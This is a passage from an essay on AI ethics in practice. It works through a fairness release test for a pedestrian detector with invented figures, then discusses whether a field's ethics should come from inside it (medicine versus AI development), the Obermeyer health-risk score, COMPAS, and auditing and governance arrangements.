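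4. Name an owner who has the skill to judge the result and the authority to act on it. Deng and colleagues report unclear ownership as a continuing problem for documentation. They also found that organisations in regulated fields such as finance often make fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assign anyone with the expertise to do it.
5. Attach the test to a document the team already uses. Practitioners struggle to keep separate documentation up to date when models change quickly, so a result that appears automatically in an existing report is more likely to stay current.
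6. Check whether the tool changes decisions. Record what the team planned to do before it saw the result and what it did afterwards.

The third step usually needs the most ethical judgement, though it looks the most technical. Someone has to decide which people to compare, what counts as harming them, and how large a difference to allow.

### A pedestrian detector

Suppose a company makes the software that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car. All the figures in this example are invented.

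The team tests each new version of the detector on recorded street scenes. The decision to release it depends largely on a report that has a single miss rate for pedestrians of all ages. In the latest test, the detector missed 200 of 4,400 pedestrians, or 4.5 percent, which is about the same as the previous version, so nobody would stop the release over it.

The team now takes the principle of justice and translates it:

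| Stage | For the detector |
|---|---|
| Principle | Justice: the car should not expose some pedestrians to much more risk than others |
| Requirement | The detector finds children about as reliably as adults |
| Measure | The share of pedestrians the detector misses, counted separately for adults and children |
| Test | The miss rate for children is at most 1.25 times the miss rate for adults |

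Separating the two groups changes the picture:

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in the test | 4,000 | 400 |
| Missed | 160 | 40 |
| Miss rate | 4% | 10% |

The limit for children is 1.25 times 4 percent, or 5 percent, and the detector misses twice that share. Since 400 children is a fairly small sample, the team also works out how far chance could explain the result. An approximate 95 percent interval for the children's miss rate is

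$$0.10\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{400}}\approx0.10\pm0.03$$

or about 7 to 13 percent. The whole interval is above 5 percent, so the team's rule blocks the release. The adult figure is also uncertain, but this makes no difference here. Allowing for chance in both groups, the detector misses children between about 1.8 and 3.5 times as often as adults.

The calculation assumes that the 400 cases are independent. Forty consecutive video frames of the same child stepping out from behind a van should count as one case. If the team counted them as forty, the interval would be much too narrow.

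#### Choosing the rule

A less extreme result would be harder to handle. If the next version missed 16 of the 400 children, the same 4 percent as for adults, the interval would run from about 2 to 6 percent, and the team could not rule out that the detector was over the 5 percent limit. At the same miss rate, the team would need to test about 1,500 children to bring the top of the interval down to 5 percent. It therefore has to decide in advance whether to release the detector if the result is uncertain. If it requires strong evidence of a problem before blocking a release, a small sample of children makes release more likely.

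The rule also has a loophole. If a new version missed 8 percent of adults, the limit for children would rise to 10 percent, and the detector could pass without improving for anybody. The team should also require that neither group's miss rate rise from one release to the next.

#### The owner and the record

The lead test engineer owns the test and can block a release. Only the head of safety can make an exception, and must sign it and give a reason. Both results appear in the release report the team already produces, so nobody has to open another form.

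In this case the test had an effect, because the team had planned to release the new version and did not. The team might now find that the training data include few children partly hidden by parked cars, and collect more. After a year the company should count how many releases the test blocked and how many exceptions the head of safety signed, and record what the engineers changed. If every block ended in an exception, the test would be fully adopted but would have no effect on releases. If the test never blocked anything, the limit might be too loose, or engineers might be fixing problems before the official test. The company could tell which by looking at the results of earlier test runs.

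#### Questions outside the test

The choice of 1.25 over 1.1 or 1.5 has no statistical basis. If the detector misses 4 percent of adults, the rule allows it to miss 50 of every 1,000 children, compared with 40 of every 1,000 adults. The engineers may have picked 1.25 because they thought the detector could meet it. Parents might reasonably want no difference, or a lower miss rate for children, who are worse at judging traffic. The team could consult parents, but its release report has no obvious place for their answer.

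The choice of groups also matters, because a detector could pass this test and still miss most wheelchair users if the team never counted them separately. Separate counts require data about people's characteristics. Morley and colleagues point out that leaving characteristics such as race out of a dataset may help prevent discrimination in lending but cause harm in medicine, where accuracy can depend on them. A privacy rule against recording pedestrians' apparent age would make this test impossible. The test is a guardrail in the sense that Morley and colleagues apply to ethics frameworks, because it can keep practitioners from crossing agreed lines without specifying what to do in each case.

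A perfect result would only mean that the detector misses children and adults equally often. Whether a 4 percent miss rate is acceptable for either group depends on the car's other sensors, its speed and its ability to brake in time. Whether the car should drive near schools, or on public roads at all, is a separate decision. The company may already have promised cars to a city by the time a version reaches the release test, so that decision belongs in a much earlier document, such as the business case, with an owner senior enough to say no.

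## Should a field's ethics come from inside it?

Engineers can regard an ethics tool as their own and still use it to apply a bad standard, so adoption figures don't show where the standard should come from. Doctors and philosophers have argued over this question for decades in medicine, where professional ethics is much older than in AI.

### The purpose of medicine

Some people believe that doctors can work out their ethics from the purpose of medicine, without borrowing rules from philosophy or law. Philosophers call ethics derived this way medicine's internal morality. Pellegrino (2005), in *The “Telos” of Medicine and the Good of the Patient*, argues that clinical medicine exists to heal a particular sick person, so its end is the patient's good. People can use medicine for other purposes, such as cutting an insurer's costs, but he judges those uses by whether they serve the patient's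 good.

Pellegrino defines the patient's good broadly, dividing it into four levels. The lowest is the medical good, the working of body and mind. The levels above it are the good as the patient sees it, the patient's dignity as a human being, and the patient's spiritual good. A blood transfusion may be medically right for a Jehovah's Witness, but on this view it can't heal that patient, because it violates a higher good.

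The best argument for an internal morality is that it gives a profession grounds to resist when society is wrong. In 1999 an international group under the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, reported on the goals of medicine. The group couldn't agree on any goals, but most members thought that people should settle them through public debate. Pellegrino dissented. If medicine's purpose is whatever a society chooses, doctors have no professional reason to refuse when the society chooses badly. *Recta Ratio Agibilium in a medical context* gives Nazi experiments and the torture of political prisoners as examples of where medicine can end up if it just follows the morals of its time.

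The bioethicists Robert Veatch and Tom Beauchamp think that medicine needs standards from outside. Veatch denies that medicine has an internal morality. Beauchamp and James Childress wrote the book that set out the four medical principles now common in AI ethics. *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?* explains that they base these principles on a common morality, which includes rules against lying and stealing and applies to all people everywhere, and therefore to doctors.

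Informed consent is probably the best evidence that a field's ethics can come from outside it. Arras (2001), in *A Method in Search of a Purpose*, recalls that many American doctors complained in the early 1970s that the duty to obtain a patient's consent had not grown out of medical practice. They were right, since it came from law and liberal political philosophy, but few people would now want a medical ethics without it.

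Medicine's purpose also can't settle every conflict between medicine's own norms. Doctors should keep their patients' secrets, but most people agree that a psychiatrist should warn someone whom a patient credibly threatens to attack. The reason is the threatened person's safety, which has nothing to do with healing the patient. Assisted suicide is a harder case because doctors have a duty not to kill and a duty to relieve suffering, and Arras sees nothing within medicine that ranks one above the other.

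Even the Nazi example partly supports the outside view, because doctors carried out the experiments and their profession didn't stop them. The Nuremberg Code, which sets rules for research on human beings, came out of a criminal trial in 1947.

Many medical norms came from both inside and outside the profession. When plague struck, doctors often fled to the countryside with their rich patrons. The modern duty to treat infectious patients developed alongside licensing, which gave doctors a legal monopoly on treating the sick. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody therefore describe medical ethics as a long conversation between the profession and society. Arras finds this the most plausible version of internal morality, but adds that this version can no longer solve moral problems from inside medicine alone.

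According to *Toward a Global Bioethics*, the World Medical Association's 2022 code of ethics appears to draw heavily on an approach like Beauchamp and Childress's. Neither of them was a doctor. A norm can start outside a profession and become part of it, so its origin is a poor predictor of whether practitioners will eventually accept it as their own.

### What AI development lacks

AI developers would find it harder than doctors to derive an ethics from their own work. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, names four things that helped principles to work in medicine and that AI development lacks:

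- Common aims: doctors and patients both want the patient to get well. A developer's employer, its customers and the people whom a system judges may all want different things, and nobody has the special standing of a patient.
- A professional history: medicine revised its norms after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people they harm.
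- Proven methods for putting principles into practice: ethics committees and professional boards judge difficult medical cases, and doctors can refer to these precedents later.
- Accountability: a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. The Association for Computing Machinery can expel a member, who can then carry on working as before.

Arras's comparison with law suggests that developers' standards of good craft, such as testing a model on data it has not seen, are not enough for an ethics. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight conditions for making law at all, including that the rules be public, clear and consistent. Arras points out that a government could meet all eight with unjust laws, and mentions apartheid South Africa. Similarly, a team can build an accurate and well-documented model for a bad purpose.

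If Mittelstadt is right, developers barely have a profession for an ethics tool to belong to, so a tool they treat as their own is more likely to become part of a particular company and take on that company's aims.

Ratti, in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, replies that the principles never depended on developers being like doctors. If they come from common morality, they apply to AI development because it is a human activity. Principles also differ from rules because people have to weigh them against each other and work out more specific standards for themselves.

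This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the principles don't apply to developers. But Mittelstadt mainly asks whether principles will change what developers do, and people can ignore a principle that applies to them. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that found that merely having a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

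Some of the comparison is out of date. The European Union's AI Act now bans certain uses of AI, and large companies employ specialists in responsible AI. But most developers still work without a licence, and their companies still answer first to shareholders.

### AI as a separate domain

In *Technology as uncharted territory*, Mussgnug (2025) makes almost the opposite diagnosis, that the search for an ethics of AI is itself the problem. Most AI systems are used in fields that already have norms, such as medicine, journalism or education. If developers think of AI as a domain of its own, those norms seem external to their work and optional.

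Mussgnug builds on contextual integrity, an idea that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed to explain privacy. Each social setting has norms about who may share what information with whom. Breaking these norms can be acceptable, but it requires a justification. Mussgnug extends the idea to a field's methods and best practices.

Mental health chatbots are one of the main examples. Companies offer them as something comparable to therapy, but some companies share what users tell the chatbots for targeted marketing, which would be a serious breach of confidence for a therapist. Poverty measurement is another example. Development economists are supposed to explain why they chose a measure and check that it captures what they mean by poverty. Machine learning researchers who estimate poverty from satellite and mobile phone data commonly skip these steps, and at least one study found that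 such estimates understate extreme poverty, so aid may go to the wrong places.

Mussgnug also criticises some of the people trying to fix this. In 2021 Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach urged AI researchers to adopt social scientists' methods for checking that a measurement matches the concept behind it. Mussgnug likes the methods but objects to presenting them as something borrowed from another field, because anyone who measures poverty should already be making these checks, including someone who does it by writing a program.

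Imported norms can also lose much of their content. Developers of educational AI have adopted some of education researchers' checks, but often only those they can reduce to a statistical test. They can then report that a measure of learning is valid without considering what pupils ought to learn.

Mussgnug's cases show that developers broke established norms, but not that they did so because they saw AI as new moral territory. A company that profits from sharing what its users confide has an obvious reason to keep doing so, however philosophers classify its product. Mussgnug acknowledges that the idea of a separate domain is convenient for developers, so it may be more an excuse for breaking the norms than a cause.

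The proposal could also preserve bad norms, since some fields have racist or sexist customs that new technology might help to change. Mussgnug therefore asks only for a presumption in favour of existing norms. General-purpose models are harder to fit to a field's norms because people use the same model in many fields. Mussgnug compares such a model to a person who goes from work to church to a friend's house and has to behave appropriately in each. No developer can foresee every setting, so the hospital or newspaper that uses a model would have to do much of the work of making it behave appropriately there.

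Hladikova and colleagues want ethics tools to be "contextualised", or expressed in the terms of a particular field, but that field could be either the developers' own or the one in which people will use the product.

### A health-risk score

The difference matters in a case that Ratti discusses, from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and others. A widely used American algorithm estimated patients' health risk to help decide who should get extra care. It used spending on health care as a stand-in for illness. But spending also depends on access to care, which varies with insurance, income and where people live. The algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than White patients who were equally sick, although it appeared to be well calibrated for both groups.

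Suppose two patients are equally ill. One has good insurance and will cost $10,000 next year. The other has trouble getting appointments and will cost $6,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly makes no statistical error, but it still ranks the second patient lower for extra care.

A tool from machine learning would probably check whether the predictions are accurate, and this model would pass. The standard should instead come from medicine, where a tool would check whether the score reflects how ill people are. Developers could still run that test in their own software.

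The purpose of medicine isn't a sufficient guide here either. Pellegrino has in mind one doctor treating one patient, and *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, which applies the same ideas to AI-assisted care, also starts from their face-to-face meeting. But a risk score ranks many people whom its makers never meet, and giving one patient a place may mean denying it to another. Arras gives rationing at the bedside as an example of something a strict internal morality would forbid. Dividing the places fairly requires a principle of justice that healing alone can't provide.

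The hospital's doctors may not know the patients who can't get appointments either. To find out what the score gets wrong, its makers would need to talk to people outside both professions.

### Convenient definitions and co-optation

Even if a tool starts with the right standard, the developers using it may be able to change what it measures. Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, point out that ethics tools set standards for AI systems but don't have to pass any test themselves. Practitioners can choose the tool with the most convenient definition of fairness or transparency. If they also set the pass mark, as in the pedestrian detector example, the tool may show only that the system meets its makers' preferences.

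Ratti describes a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused the program of discrimination. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that its scores were well calibrated, meaning roughly that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending for Black and White defendants. ProPublica instead compared how often Black and White defendants who did not reoffend had been marked as high risk. Both measures are recognised statistical definitions of fairness. Under its own definition, the company saw no need to change anything. It may have sincerely believed its definition was better, but it also had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

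Sina Fazelpour and David Danks make the related complaint that AI practitioners adopt ready-made ethics tools without questioning their assumptions. Ratti thinks this is partly unfair and favours a division of labour in which some ethicists argue about which commitments matter and people with more technical expertise build them into systems. This is a sensible way to organise expertise, but the first group needs some way to make the second follow its conclusions. Ratti acknowledges that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept ethical constraints, especially those that would reduce profits.

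Lange and colleagues concede a more general risk of co-optation. Their workshops at Google gained engineers' trust partly by connecting ethics to what a team already wanted. They worry that once people value ethics as "good for the product", they may no longer be able to use it to challenge the product's direction. A company can also welcome critics without letting them change its objectives, and it may reduce even a written commitment to a task that fits its existing plan. These risks don't justify making tools seem foreign, because a checklist that nobody opens won't change a product's direction either.

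### When ethics costs money

Lange and colleagues have two main replies to the worry about co-optation. One is benevolent challenge, in which facilitators question a team's assumptions as partners in a shared inquiry, acknowledge the team's constraints, and invite the team to challenge them in return. The other is negotiating a workshop's goals openly beforehand, so that any disagreement between the facilitators and the team comes out early.

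This kind of challenge can change a conversation. In one workshop, a senior manager presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for decisions already made, while junior members mostly stayed silent. The facilitators collected written answers before the next discussion and invited the junior engineers to speak. By the afternoon, these engineers were raising concerns about the manager's earlier points. Lange and colleagues do not report that any of the decisions changed.

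Suppose the company behind a health-risk score discovers that the score underestimates the risk for patients with poor access to care. A corrected score would put thousands more people into care programmes that the company's customers pay for, and some customers would switch to a cheaper rival. A facilitator could help the engineers see the problem and speak up, and open negotiation might reveal whether management would consider a change. But if management refuses, neither approach gives anyone the power to overrule it. The facilitators in this kind of programme are also company employees, and Lange and colleagues accept that conflicts between commercial and social aims need forms of governance beyond workshops.

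*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) goes a little further by proposing internal audits, in which companies check their systems against their own declared principles before deployment, using a risk analysis of how each system could fail to meet them. Morley and colleagues see promise in this because the auditors, a separate team of employees, can have full access to the data. But these auditors may have conflicts of interest, and almost any system can satisfy a vague enough principle.

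External auditors have less reason to protect a launch, but they tend to examine only parts of a system, often start after people are already using it, and may lack the access or computing power to test it properly.

Morley and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the work between an independent board and the company's developers, an arrangement they call ethics as a service. The board would write an ethical code together with people the company's systems affect, approve a list of tools, and audit the whole company's behaviour. Developers would decide what each principle means for their product, choose tools from the list, and publish their reasons. In the health-risk case, the board could refuse to approve any test that uses spending to measure illness. Developers could still interpret the principles to suit themselves, but they would have to defend their interpretation in public.

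The weak point is the board's limited power. Morley and colleagues say that its members could sign non-disclosure agreements in return for access to code and data, which might stop them from warning the public about what they find. A company that appoints and pays the board can also replace it. The arrangement was largely untested when Morley and colleagues proposed it. Three of them worked for Digital Catapult, which was trying out part of the idea, and a fourth chaired its ethics board.

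Unlike a board, a regulator can fine a company or keep its product off the market without the managers' agreement. If the law binds every competitor, doing the right thing also puts a company at less of a commercial disadvantage, because the cheaper rival would have to correct its score too. Law therefore addresses commercial conflict much better than a skilful facilitator can, but it depends on enforcement. Mussgnug notes that American health privacy rules go unenforced for mental health AI systems.

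Mittelstadt goes further and suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. A licence might make it easier for an engineer to refuse an order, since the employer couldn't simply find another licensed engineer with lower standards. It would do less to change the business model behind the order. Mittelstadt argues that AI ethics must also apply to organisations.

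### Native tools and independent checks

One way to decide how native a tool should be is to ask whether it has to work for people who would rather not find a problem. An exercise for imagining possible harms should feel as familiar as possible, because a reluctant team will get nothing from it. Someone other than the users needs to control any tool that has to work even when they are reluctant.

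For the health-risk score, the work might divide as follows:

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look for possible harms | Developers, with tools in their own terms | They know the system and can still change it cheaply |
| Run the tests | Developers, in their usual software | They can test every version |
| Choose the measure and the pass mark | Clinicians and patients, with technical advice | Developers might choose a test that the score already passes |
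| Decide whether to release a score that fails | Someone whose targets do not depend on the launch | The launch team has a stake in the answer |
| Check that the company does all this | An outside auditor or regulator | Managers may have a stake in the answer too |

An independent check needs authority from outside the team, but it can still use the team's own terms and materials. An auditor can write in terms of test sets and error rates, and can read the reports that the team already produces. Distance in authority may be why a check works, though the externality argument can make every kind of distance between a tool and a team look like a fault. Medicine combines internal practice with outside authority. Doctors ask for consent as part of ordinary care, and medical boards and courts deal with those who don't.

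Using the same document for internal discussion and outside review would be a mistake. Engineers may stop writing down their doubts if they know a regulator will read them. A company could keep its early discussions private and send only test results and release decisions to the auditor, but then it could also hide an awkward finding in the private notes. A duty to report serious risks, wherever people first noticed them, would make such findings harder to hide.

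Independent checks are also expensive, and a small company may struggle to pay for them. Morley and colleagues suggest matching oversight to risk. A program that recommends films probably doesn't need an outside auditor, but a score that affects who gets medical care should have one, even if its developers are conscientious and use their own tools well.
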